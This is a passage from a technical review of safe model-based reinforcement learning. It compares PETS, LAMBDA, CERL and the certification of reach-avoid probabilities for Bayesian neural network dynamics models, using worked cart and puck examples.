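| BNN, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −2.37 | −0.41 | −174.2 |
| BNN, $\alpha = 1.0$ | −2.42 | −0.55 | −171.1 |

On Wet-Chicken and the turbine, the ordinary network had the smallest squared prediction error of the five models but led to some of the worst policies. It did poorly on log-likelihood, which also measures how well a model predicts the spread of outcomes. So modelling the spread helped the policy even where it did not improve the average prediction. Too much uncertainty also did harm. Depeweg and colleagues believe that the Gaussian process failed on the Industrial Benchmark because its predicted uncertainty became very large over 75 steps.

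The turbine result is less practical than it sounds, because no policy ran on a real turbine. An ordinary neural network, fitted to 40,000 sensor readings from a real turbine, generated the training data and also scored the finished policies. In all three tasks, the policies were optimised for average cost, and guarding against the worst cases was left to future work.

### Planning with an ensemble

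Chua and colleagues used a probabilistic ensemble of five networks in place of an approximate posterior. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), has no explicit policy. At every step it does the following:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions.
2. It simulates each sequence with a cloud of particles, each of which starts at the current state and moves according to one of the five networks.
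3. It averages the predicted reward over the particles and proposes new sequences close to the best ones.
4. After a few rounds it takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

On half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the final performance of leading model-free methods while using 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimization (PPO). This 2018 result showed that neural network models could learn quickly and still perform well in the long run, provided that they represented uncertainty.

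Replanning also lets the controller react when the cart slides further than expected. But PETS maximises average reward over plausible models, which makes it risk-neutral. When the cart overshoots at 8.2 metres before its test run, the five equally likely networks together give a 1 in 220 chance of a fall within the second. With a penalty of 100, that risk lowers the expected reward by about half a point, so the planner will take it if arriving one second earlier gains a full point.

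Chua and colleagues also warn that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary for inputs far from its training data, which can disrupt planning. Near the cliff, where the cart has no data, only disagreement between the five networks can therefore indicate that the predictions are unreliable.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

LAMBDA separates safety from reward. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent receives a cost signal alongside the reward, for example 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle. Let $J(\pi, p)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$, $J^c(\pi, p)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the budget. LAMBDA aims to solve

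$$\max_{\pi}\; \max_{p_w \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p_w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p_{w'} \in \mathcal{P}} J^c(\pi, p_{w'}) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models that are plausible given the data. The reward comes from the most favourable model in the set, which encourages the agent to try things that might pay off. The cost comes from the least favourable one, which may be a different model.

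Nobody can search the whole set, so LAMBDA draws five networks from an approximate posterior, a Gaussian fitted to the weights that training passes through. From states in the recorded data it simulates 15 steps under each network and adds learned estimates of the reward and cost still to come. It then keeps the highest of the five reward figures and the highest of the five cost figures. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of cost in the policy's objective, and after each update it changes to

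$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(J^c - d)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a step size. The price of cost rises as long as the pessimistic estimate exceeds the budget and falls once it is below.

The experiments used six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots steer to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The budget was 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA saw only small camera images. After one or two million steps, its average cost was between 9.1 and 23.1, depending on the task. It was the only method tested that stayed within the budget on all six. It failed to learn the box-pushing task because the box hid the goal from the camera, but it succeeded when the experimenters made the box partly transparent.

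Averaged over the six tasks, LAMBDA earned about 1.5 times the reward of PPO trained without any constraint. Most of that total comes from one task, a walking robot, on which LAMBDA earned 5.4 times as much as PPO. On the other five, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 times PPO's reward. Constrained policy optimization, a model-free method, averaged 0.98 on those five but exceeded the budget every time.

The most relevant comparison for this view is between LAMBDA and a version that replaces its two maxima with an average over the five networks. The averaging version generally found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn the button task. So in these tests, guarding against the worse models improved safety more than averaging did with the same model.

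### Bayesian dynamics models in 2026

Ensembles remain the usual choice in model-based reinforcement learning, and the Mini Wheelbot's racing policy relied on one. Research on BNNs continues, partly to find ways to update the posterior after every transition instead of retraining on the whole dataset. A model updated this way could start adapting as soon as the cart reaches wet rails.

*Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (Wright, Jing and colleagues, 2026) treats the layers of a network as successive time steps of a physical system. A forward pass carries means and covariances through the layers to the prediction. When the real outcome arrives, a backward pass corrects the distribution over the weights layer by layer, using formulas from Kalman smoothing, a standard technique for estimating the state of a moving system. Unlike earlier methods of this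 kind, this one accounts for correlations between the neurons in a layer. An update takes about a millisecond.

On a version of CartPole, it had the lowest one-step error of the five models tested, at 0.082, compared with 0.092 for an ordinary network and 0.097 for a Gaussian process limited to the latest 500 samples. On the Siemens Industrial Benchmark, it had the lowest average errors of the four neural networks, both at one step and over longer rollouts. Over ten steps, its error averaged 36, compared with 54 for an ordinary network. The second-best model, an older method called the Kalman Bayesian neural network, averaged 40, a difference within the margin of error.

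Two of the CartPole results give less reason to rely on the uncertainty. The Kalman Bayesian neural network had a clearly better one-step likelihood, despite its larger errors. The new method's error grew from 0.08 after one step to 1.45 after ten, about the same as for the ordinary network and the Gaussian process.

These experiments measured only prediction and included no policy or safety test. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units each. Doubling the width of the layers makes each update take about 32 times as much computation, according to Wright and colleagues' formula. They also point out that the mathematics assumes a system that doesn't change, so the method adapts to changes without a proper model of them.

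### What a limit on average cost permits

LAMBDA's constraint applies to the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. A robot that touches an obstacle in 25 steps of every episode satisfies a budget of 25. So does one that has 39 episodes without contact and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth touching an obstacle. The average also covers the starting states, so a policy that always fails from one rare starting position can satisfy the constraint.

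As and colleagues note that one can read the constraint as a bound on the probability of harmful states. How useful the bound is depends on the budget. If $C$ is the number of harmful steps in an episode, then

$$\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

With a budget of 0.01, the inequality limits violations to at most 1% of episodes, but with a budget of 25 it allows one in every episode. For the cart, the engineer could assign a cost of 1 to a fall and end the run there, so that the expected cost equals the probability of a fall. She could not set the budget to zero, because under a model with Gaussian noise every plan has some chance of ending in a fall.

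The budget also applies only to the finished policy. During training, LAMBDA's average cost over the six tasks was 36 units per 1,000 steps, well above the 25 allowed. On the first navigation task, LAMBDA accumulated about 34,000 units over a million steps, or roughly half an hour on a real robot. When training costs are measured relative to those of unconstrained PPO, two model-free methods with the same kind of constraint had somewhat lower costs on average than LAMBDA.

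### Pessimism from five samples

The worst model in the plausible set would give an upper bound on the cost if the set contained the true dynamics, an assumption that As and colleagues state openly. Even if the assumption holds, the worst of five random samples gives no such bound. The chance that five independent draws all miss the worst 10% of the posterior is $0.9^5$, or 59%. A 95% chance of including at least one model from the worst 5% requires 59 draws.

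When bad models are rare, a pessimistic estimate that takes the worst of five sampled models can put the risk below the plain average. After its test run, the overshooting cart has a 1 in 29,000 chance of going over the edge within the second, averaged over the posterior. Most of that risk comes from the network with the slipperiest track, which has a posterior probability of only 0.12%. Five draws include that network 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, the worst of the five gives a risk of at most 1 in 31,600, which is below the average. LAMBDA draws new samples at every update, so a model this rare would still influence the policy about once in 160 updates.

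More samples would fix this, though they would take more computing time, unless all the plausible models were wrong in the same way. The five networks for the cart all assume equal friction along the track, so no number of samples from them would reveal the wet half. Whether a BNN's posterior is broad enough to include the truth depends on its calibration.

### Rare failures and the practitioners' reply

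The low costs in Safety Gym come from ten evaluation episodes for each trained agent. Ten episodes without a serious accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 26%, and fifty such episodes with a rate of up to 6%. Rare accidents also barely change the average cost. A collision that happens once in 1,000 episodes and has a cost of 100 adds only 0.1 to an average of 11. The results also cannot reflect hazards that the simulator leaves out.

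Practitioners can reply that they are improving on controllers that ignore uncertainty, and that nobody could offer a guarantee for systems of this size anyway. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, observe that the methods with strong guarantees mostly rely on Gaussian processes and policies with few parameters, which makes them hard to scale. Their own method, CERL, learns from images and keeps LAMBDA's pessimism about cost, but it enforces the constraint differently. In essence it maximises

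$$J(\pi) + \eta \log\left(d - J^c_{\max}(\pi)\right),$$

where $J^c_{\max}$ is the highest cost estimate among the sampled models and $\eta$ is a small positive number. As that estimate approaches the budget, the logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back before it crosses the boundary.

On three navigation tasks with extra obstacles, CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while LAMBDA and constrained policy optimization each needed roughly 1.5 million steps to get within it. By the end, LAMBDA performed slightly better than CERL on one task. CERL differs from LAMBDA in using a new optimiser and in replacing the approximate posterior with an ensemble, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better uncertainty estimates from that of better enforcement. CERL's developers believe the new optimiser played a crucial role.

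This is a fair reply where violations are minor and frequent. If a warehouse robot's collisions only scratch its paint, engineers can count them, and a method that halves the count is useful even without a proof. But the cart's owner cannot tolerate a single fall, so the limits that As and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper matter to her. CERL's theory requires smooth dynamics and a policy that is safe from the start, among other conditions. They consider these conditions so hard to meet that a general guarantee of safe exploration is practically impossible, and they add that many real applications need a limit that holds in every state. Later algorithms such as ActSafe are proven safe during learning, but under explicit assumptions about the real dynamics.

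## The view that a policy should be certified against the posterior

The planners described so far estimate risk from a few sampled models or from simplified distributions, and these estimates can be too high or too low. Researchers in formal verification instead want a certificate, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the policy stays safe under the learned model. An unlucky sample of models cannot make this bound too high, so the engineer only has to judge whether the learned model is right.

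In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues introduced a method for computing such bounds for BNN dynamics models over many steps. To their knowledge, this was an open problem at the time. In a later paper, Wicker and colleagues added algorithms that search for the policy with the highest bound. Both papers bound the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that the cart reaches the goal within $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe state.

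### Why nobody can compute the exact probability

The network in most of the later experiments has one hidden layer of 50 units. It predicts four state variables from their current values and two action variables, which takes 554 weights. Even for a single step, the predictive distribution is an integral over all of these weights and has no closed form.

The next step is harder because the cart's position after one second is a distribution, and the network has to process all of it. A non-linear network turns this distribution into one with no simple formula, which then becomes the input for the following second. PILCO's Gaussian approximation avoids this difficulty but gives no guarantee about the direction of the error.

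### Working backwards from the goal

Wicker and colleagues start at the end of the run. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success for a cart that is in state $x$ at step $k$. At the last step, the cart has succeeded if it is in the goal $G$ and failed otherwise. At any earlier step, a cart in the safe set $S$ moves once more and then succeeds with whatever probability belongs to the state where it lands. This gives the recursion

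$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), \mathcal{D})\, dx'.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_S$ does the same for the safe set. Both are 0 in an unsafe state, so a cart that has gone over the cliff can't succeed later. The policy $\pi_k$ may differ from step to step, since a cart with two seconds left may need a different push from one with twenty. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability from the starting state $x_0$.

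Working backwards avoids repeatedly propagating a distribution through the network. Each application of the recursion needs only a one-step prediction from a known state. This works because the definition draws new weights at every step, so given the cart's current state, its future does not depend on its past.

There are still infinitely many states $x$, and the integral still has no closed form. Wicker and colleagues deal with both problems by computing $K_k$, a lower bound on $V_k$.

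### Cells, noise and weights

The method first divides the safe set and the goal into finitely many cells. Each cell $q$ gets a single number $K_k(q)$, which must be a lower bound for every state in the cell.

A simplified cart shows what this involves. Suppose the motor brings the cart back to 2 metres per second at the start of every step, so that its state is just its position. Suppose also that any position between 8 and 9 metres counts as the goal, whatever the speed. The model is

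$$x' = x + w + \text{noise},$$

with a single weight $w$, the distance the cart covers in one second. After the test run, the posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian with a mean of 1.52 metres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The noise from the uneven rails also has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Let cell B be the stretch from 6.7 to 7.2 metres.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in principle a cart starting in B could land anywhere. The method therefore chooses a probability $\eta$ and considers only noise within $\pm\epsilon$ in each component of the state, where

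$$\epsilon = \sqrt{2\sigma^2}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(\eta)$$

is the distance that the noise stays within with probability $\eta$. (The function $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, which gives the probabilities of a Gaussian.) For $\eta = 0.99$, the value in both papers, $\epsilon$ is about 2.6 standard deviations, or 13 centimetres for the cart. With $n$ state variables, all the noise components stay within the limit with probability $\eta^n$. The method counts every other case as a failure.

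A weight works for the whole cell if the cart, starting from B, lands between 8 and 9 metres even from the worst position in the cell and with the worst noise within the limit. So $w$ must be at least 1.43 metres, or a cart starting at 6.7 metres could stop short, and at most 1.67 metres, or a cart starting at 7.2 metres could overshoot. Just over 96% of the posterior probability lies between those values.

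One step before the end, landing in the goal is all that matters. Earlier, the cart may land in cells with different bounds, so the method divides the range from 0 to 1 at thresholds $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_{n_p} = 1$. For each interval between neighbouring thresholds it defines a set of weights,

$$H_i = \left\{ w : v_{i-1} \le K_{k+1}(q') \le v_i \;\text{ for every cell } q' \text{ that the system can enter from } q \right\},$$

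where "can enter" covers every starting state in $q$ and all noise within the limit. Wicker and colleagues call $H_i$ a projecting weight set. The lower bound is then

$$K_N(q) = \mathbf{1}_G(q), \qquad K_k(q) = \mathbf{1}_G(q) + \mathbf{1}_S(q)\;\eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1} \int_{H_i} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Each set of weights contributes its posterior probability multiplied by $v_{i-1}$, the lowest bound among the cells the cart can move to under those weights.

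More thresholds give a tighter bound. Suppose 60% of the posterior sends a cell to places with a bound of at least 0.9, and another 30% sends it to places with a bound of at least 0.5. In one dimension, a single threshold at 0.9 gives $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.6$, or 0.53, and one at 0.5 gives 0.45. Using both gives 0.68. All three results are valid, so a poor choice of thresholds only loosens the bound.

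### Boxes of weights

For the one-weight cart, $H_i$ is easy to find. For a network with hundreds of weights nobody can compute it exactly, so the algorithm collects pieces of it. The published version uses one threshold and repeats the following steps for every cell, going backwards in time:

1. It sets the threshold $v_1$ to the highest bound found at the following time step among the cells near $q$.
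2. It draws a network from the posterior and widens each weight into a small interval. The result is a box of weights.
3. It pushes the cell, the policy's actions in that cell and the weight box through the network together. After adding $\epsilon$ in every direction, it has a box that contains every possible next state.
4. It keeps the weight box if every cell touched by that box of next states has a bound of at least $v_1$.
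5. After a set number of draws, it adds up the posterior probability of the kept boxes and multiplies the total by $v_1$ and $\eta^n$.

For cell B, a weight box from 1.45 to 1.55 metres puts the cart between 8.02 and 8.88 metres, so the algorithm keeps the box. A box from 1.40 to 1.50 metres could leave the cart at 7.97 metres, so the algorithm rejects the whole box, although most of its weights would have been fine.

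Kept boxes can overlap. For example, a box from 1.45 to 1.55 metres and one from 1.50 to 1.60 metres overlap by 5 centimetres, and adding their probabilities would count the overlap twice. The algorithm therefore splits overlapping boxes into pieces that don't overlap before adding the probabilities.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) developed the weight-box method for single predictions in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They wanted the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps a whole set of slightly altered inputs to the same region of outputs. A cell of states is also a set of inputs, so the method applies to it too.

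### Interval arithmetic

Step 3 works through the network one layer at a time. If an input lies between 2 and 3 and its weight between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. With negative numbers, the algorithm multiplies each end point of one interval by each end point of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four products. It adds these intervals for all the inputs of a unit and then applies the unit's activation function to both ends of the sum. This is valid because the method assumes that the activation function never decreases, which is true of nearly all common ones. According to Wicker and colleagues, the procedure takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

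The resulting box always contains the true outcomes but is often too large, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input between 2 and 3, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, so deeper networks tend to get looser bounds.

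Linear bound propagation is tighter because it encloses each layer between two linear functions of the input, which preserves some of these connections. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023) also gives tighter bounds. It treats the layers of a BNN as the time steps of a random system and uses dynamic programming to bound the network's predictions over a set of inputs. Adams and colleagues developed it for robustness to altered inputs, not for trajectories.

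The width of the weight boxes is a harder problem. If the posterior is a Gaussian with independent weights, a box centred on its mean and extending two standard deviations each way contains 95% of the probability for one weight, but less than one part in 100 billion for 554 weights together. For all 554, a box extending three standard deviations contains 22%, and one extending four contains 97%. A box that wide can produce a range of predictions too wide to pass the check in step 4. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues found that wider boxes improved the bound for a simulated robot car, but they warn that very wide ones would weaken it.

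Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the inference method in most of the later experiments, avoids this problem because it represents the posterior by a list of sampled networks. Each sample is a single point, so no weight interval is needed, and the integral becomes the share of samples that pass the check. The bound then applies only to that list. If 500 independent samples all pass, networks that fail could still make up to 0.6% of the posterior probability, at 95% confidence.

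### Why the bound is valid

Theorem 1 in both papers states that for every cell $q$ and every step $k$,

$$\inf_{x \in q} V_k(x) \ge K_k(q),$$

provided the sets $H_i$ do not overlap. The left-hand side is the success probability from the worst state in the cell.

The proof also runs backwards. At step $N$ the two sides are equal. Suppose that the inequality holds at step $k+1$, and take any state $x$ in a safe cell $q$. Writing $\xi$ for the noise, the integral in the recursion for $V_k$ satisfies

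$$\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), \mathcal{D})\, dx' \;\ge\; \eta^n \int \inf_{\xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} V_{k+1}\big(f_w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \xi\big)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\ge\; \eta^n \sum_{i} v_{i-1} \int_{H_i} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The middle expression drops all noise beyond the limit and assumes the worst noise within it. Since a probability is never negative, dropping cases cannot raise the total. The right-hand expression uses the fact that weights in $H_i$ always lead to cells with a bound of at least $v_{i-1}$. Weights that belong to no $H_i$ contribute zero.

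Two shortcuts in the algorithm lower the bound further. Interval arithmetic makes the box of next states too large, so some good weights fail the check, and random sampling misses others. None of these weights count toward the bound. The algorithm can compute the final integral exactly for a Gaussian posterior, but for other posteriors Wicker and colleagues suggest numerical or Monte Carlo integration, whose errors can make the computed bound too high or too low.

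### The cart in two steps

Suppose that the kept boxes for cell B contain 95% of the posterior, slightly less than the 96% that an exact calculation would find. One step before the end, the bound for B is

$$K_{N-1}(\text{B}) = 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405.$$

Let cell A be the short stretch from 5.40 to 5.45 metres. Weights that hold about 94% of the posterior send all of A into B, and suppose the algorithm finds boxes containing 90%. Two steps before the end, the bound for A is

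$$K_{N-2}(\text{A}) = 0.9405 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 \approx 0.838.$$

So under this model, a cart that starts anywhere in A with two seconds left reaches the goal safely with probability at least 83.8%.

This model is simple enough to calculate the exact probabilities. From the worst point in B, the cart succeeds 99.9% of the time. From the worst point in A, it fails about 5 times in a million, whereas the certificate allows a failure rate of up to 16%. One reason for the gap is that the bound combines the worst starting position with the worst noise, which rarely occur together. Another is that the example counts only landings inside B, while the full algorithm also counts landings just outside it if the neighbouring cells have high enough bounds.

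A low bound is therefore weak evidence of danger. In one of the 2021 experiments, the states directly behind an obstacle got a bound of zero, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely.

### The ceiling set by the noise

The factor $\eta^n$ enters the bound at every step. A cell that is at least $T$ steps from the goal can therefore never have a bound above

$$\eta^{nT},$$

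even if the network's predictions are perfect. Wicker and colleagues do not state this ceiling, but it follows directly from their recursion. With $\eta = 0.99$ and four state variables, it is 0.961 after one step, 0.669 after ten and 0.134 after fifty.

An engineer can raise the ceiling by choosing a larger $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.9999$, the ceiling is still 0.980 after fifty steps. But $\epsilon$ grows from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, so the check for the cart must allow for 19 centimetres of noise in each direction instead of 13, and fewer weights pass. This loss is acceptable when the noise is small compared with the cells, but large otherwise.

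Some of the published bounds are hard to reconcile with the ceiling. On a course with one obstacle, the certified policy's bound averages 0.789 over all cells and is above zero in 80.8% of them, so it averages 0.976 over the cells where it is above zero. But the bound cannot exceed 0.961 outside the goal. At least 40% of the cells with a bound above zero would therefore have to lie inside the goal, even if the policy could reach the goal from all the others in one step. The 2021 paper also reports bounds close to 1 for states many steps from the goal.

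The most likely explanation is that the experiments left out the factor $\eta^n$, which is also missing from the printed algorithm for choosing actions. If so, the reported figures are bounds for a model whose noise never exceeds $\epsilon$, and the bounds for Gaussian noise would be lower. The appendix doesn't give the noise variance, and its equations for the simulated vehicle contain no noise, so the omission may matter little for that vehicle, though it would matter for a cart on uneven rails.

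### Choosing the policy with the highest bound

So far the policy has been fixed. Wicker and colleagues also use the recursion to find a policy, one that is maximally certified, or "max-cert", meaning that no other policy has a higher bound for any cell. At each step, the algorithm picks the action that gives the cell the highest bound:

$$K^*_k(q) = \sup_{u} \left( \mathbf{1}_G(q) + \mathbf{1}_S(q)\;\eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1} \int_{H_i(u)} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \right).$$

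Here $H_i(u)$ is the projecting weight set for the action $u$. Theorem 2 states that actions chosen this way form a max-cert policy and that the resulting bound is still valid.

This is dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time, starting from the end. It works because the best action in a cell does not depend on how the cart got there, and $K^*_{k+1}$ already reflects the best choices for all later steps. Suppose that in cell A the cart could also use a gentler push that, under 99% of the posterior, moves it to a cell with a bound of 0.8. The bound for that push is $0.8 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.784$. The original push gives 0.838, so the algorithm keeps it.

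Both papers print Theorem 2 with $v_i$ in place of $v_{i-1}$, which must be a slip, because the upper end of each interval does not give a lower bound. Take cell A with a single threshold at 0.9405, and suppose the 10% of the posterior outside the kept boxes always sends the cart over the cliff. The true success probability is then at most 0.9, but the printed formula would give a lower bound of $0.99 \times (1 \times 0.9 + 0.9405 \times 0.1)$, or 0.984. The formula with $v_{i-1}$ gives 0.838.

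The algorithm can't try every action in a continuous range, so it tries a finite number, which is 100 in the main experiments. For each action, it draws 250 networks from the posterior, finds the worst bound among the cells that each network could lead to, and averages the 250 results. The resulting policy is a table with one action for every cell and time step.

Choosing the best of 100 sampled averages brings back the optimiser's curse. If each of 100 pushes sends the cart to the goal under 90% of the posterior, an estimate from 250 draws has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With independent draws for each push, the best push would appear to work under almost 95% of the posterior. An engineer who used this figure as the bound would set the bound too high, and the error would carry over into the calculation for earlier steps. She can avoid this by rerunning the certification algorithm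 on the finished policy with newly drawn networks.

A max-cert policy has the highest provable safety, but not necessarily the highest actual safety. Suppose one push succeeds with probability 0.99 under the model but has a certified lower bound of only 0.80, because the network is hard to analyse there. Another succeeds with probability 0.95 and has a bound of 0.90. The algorithm selects the second push, which raises the guarantee but also raises the cart's probability of failure under the model from 0.01 to 0.05. Wicker and colleagues therefore do not claim that their policies maximise the reach-avoid probability itself.

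The search also ignores reward, except that the cart has to arrive in time, so a slow policy counts as much as a fast one with the same bound. The 2021 version starts from a neural network policy trained for reward and adjusts its parameters by gradient descent to raise both the reward and the bound. This is possible because the bound changes smoothly enough with the policy's parameters. Gradient descent may miss the best policy, but it can improve on the initial one.

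### Training a neural network to act safely

A table needs an entry for every cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For larger problems, Wicker and colleagues replace the table with small neural networks, one for each time step. They train the network for the last step first and use its parameters as the starting point for the network one step earlier.

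Training uses the bounds already computed for the following step. Let $A_k$ be the set of states whose bound at step $k+1$ is at least a chosen level $p_t$, and $R_k$ the set of states whose bound is at most $1 - p_t$. Let $\bar{f}$ be the average next state that a sample of networks from the posterior predicts when the policy acts in state $x$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is in essence

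$$L(x) = \alpha\, \mathrm{dist}(\bar{f}, A_k) - (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{dist}(\bar{f}, R_k),$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance from a point to the nearest state in a set. The loss falls when the policy steers towards states with high bounds and away from states with low ones. In the experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so distance from the bad states counts three times as much as closeness to the good ones. (The paper prints the two signs the other way round, which would train the policy to do the opposite of what its text describes. It also prints a sum of predicted states where the distance needs an average.)

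A certificate has to cover the whole cell, but a policy with a low loss at one point may still act badly a few centimetres away. Wicker and colleagues therefore train on a robust loss, the highest value of $L$ over all states within a small distance of $x$. Finding this maximum exactly would be slow, so they use interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound, which gradient descent can then lower. Adversarial training uses the same idea to make image classifiers resistant to small changes in their inputs.

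A low robust loss does not prove that a policy is safe, because the loss depends on an average prediction and on distances, not on probabilities of success. The guarantee comes from running the certification algorithm on the trained policy. Certifying a neural policy takes slightly more work than certifying a table, which prescribes the same action throughout a cell. A neural policy's push might vary from 0.9 to 1.1 within one cell, so the algorithm computes an interval that contains all these actions and passes it to the dynamics model along with the cell. The wider this interval is, the lower the bound tends to be.

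### What the certificate guarantees

The calculation gives a number $K_0(q)$ for every cell $q$. This number is a lower bound on the probability that the policy, starting from any state in $q$, reaches the goal within $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe state. The bound holds if the dynamics follow the BNN's predictive distribution, with Gaussian noise of the assumed variance.

The guaranteed probability is an average over the posterior, and very different posteriors can give the same average. For example, a cart in cell B with one second left has a bound of 0.9405. Every plausible model of the track may give a success rate of about 94%, or the cart may almost always succeed on tracks with 95% of the posterior probability and always fail on the rest. The real track stays the same from run to run, so in the second case there is a 5% chance that the owner's cart will fail every time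 from that cell.

Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid only for the posterior they computed. In the supplement to the 2021 paper, they argue that it makes sense to verify a policy against one's beliefs about unknown dynamics. They add that if those beliefs are flawed, for example because the posterior approximation is too crude, the computed probability of safety may not match the true one. In the earlier example, the cart travels 1.8 metres in a second on wet rails and would miss the goal half of the time from the far end of cell B, but the certificate for that cell would still be 0.9405.

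## How learned and certified policies compare, and what certification costs

In their main experiments, Wicker and colleagues compare a learned policy and a certified policy on the same dynamics model. The policies control a simulated point mass, or puck, that has to reach a goal region on a plane without touching an obstacle. The puck's state is its two-dimensional position and velocity, and an action is a two-dimensional force. Momentum makes the task harder because the puck can't stop immediately. According to its equations of motion, stopping from the highest speed the experiments allow takes six time steps of full force against its direction of travel.

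The first layout, v1, has one obstacle directly between the start and the goal. The second, v2, adds two more that block off one side. The third, Zigzag, has five interleaved triangles that the puck must steer around.

### Results on the three layouts

The learned policy comes from the usual learning cycle. Its reward is the distance moved towards the goal, minus a penalty for being close to an obstacle. In v1, for example, the policy collected data in 15 rounds of 20 runs, with at most 25 steps per run, for up to 7,500 transitions. The dynamics model is a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 units, represented by 500 sampled networks (250 in Zigzag). The search for the certified policy covers 100 actions per cell and a horizon of 50 time steps.

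| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| v1 | Certified | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| v2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| v2 | Certified | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Certified | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Simulated success is the share of 500 runs that reached the goal safely. The average bound is the mean over all cells, including those where the bound is zero.

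The certified policy's average bound is 3.1 to 3.8 times the learned policy's. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine for one layout, which the table does not support.) The reason for the improvement differs by layout. Dividing the average bound by the share in the last column gives the average over the cells that have a bound. In v1 this average rises from 0.33 to 0.98, so the certified policy mostly has much higher bounds in cells where the learned policy already had a weak one. In Zigzag it falls from 0.98 to 0.78, but the certified policy has a bound in 91% of the cells, compared with 19% for the learned policy.

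Simulated failures also fall, from about a fifth of runs with the learned policy to 6% with the certified policy in v1 and v2, and to almost none in Zigzag. These drops are far larger than chance would explain in 500 runs. Wicker and colleagues attribute them to the policies' different objectives. The learned policy receives only a graded penalty for passing through an obstacle, so a shortcut can still be worthwhile, whereas the certified policy gets no credit for a run that touches one.

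This explanation also limits what can be concluded about certification from the comparison. Raising the penalty, or limiting the expected number of collisions as LAMBDA does, might have removed many of the failures without any proof. The experiments include neither change as a baseline. The results also leave out how much reward the certified policy earns and how long it takes to reach the goal, so the effect of the extra safety on performance is unknown.

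### Simulated on the model or on the real equations

The paper is inconsistent about where the 500 runs took place. Its text says the plotted trajectories of both policies were simulated on the BNN, but the caption for the certified policy's trajectories places them in the "real environment". No physical puck was involved, so this must mean a simulator that uses the puck's true equations.

The success rate was probably measured by simulating the BNN rather than the true equations. The text describes it as an estimate of the reach-avoid probability, which the paper defines on the BNN, and Wicker and colleagues state that they simulated the learned model in their 2021 experiments. If so, the success rate of 1.00 in Zigzag is no evidence of how the policy performs under the true equations, because a policy that exploited an error in the BNN would score just as well.

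### Unsafe policy or loose proof

A cell can have a low bound because the policy is unsafe there or because the proof is loose. Simulation on the BNN helps to distinguish these cases, because it estimates the success probability $V$ that the bound $K$ is meant to approach from below. The shortfall of the bound from 1 splits into two parts:

$$1 - K = (1 - V) + (V - K).$$

The first part is the policy's failure rate under the model, and the second is the looseness of the proof.

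The numbers for the three layouts do not allow this calculation, because the bound is an average over the whole grid, while the plotted runs start from a single state. In v1, the certified policy succeeds in 94% of runs, but the average bound among cells with a bound above zero is 98%. These percentages are compatible if the runs began in a cell whose bound is below that average, but the paper doesn't report the bound for the starting cell.

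The 2021 experiments allow a proper comparison because Wicker and colleagues averaged the bound over only the cells where the simulated runs began. They used 100 runs for each estimate and chose cells close to the goal. The open-field task has no obstacles.

| Task and vehicle | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, puck | Learned | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.294 |
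| Open field, puck | Certified | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.026 |
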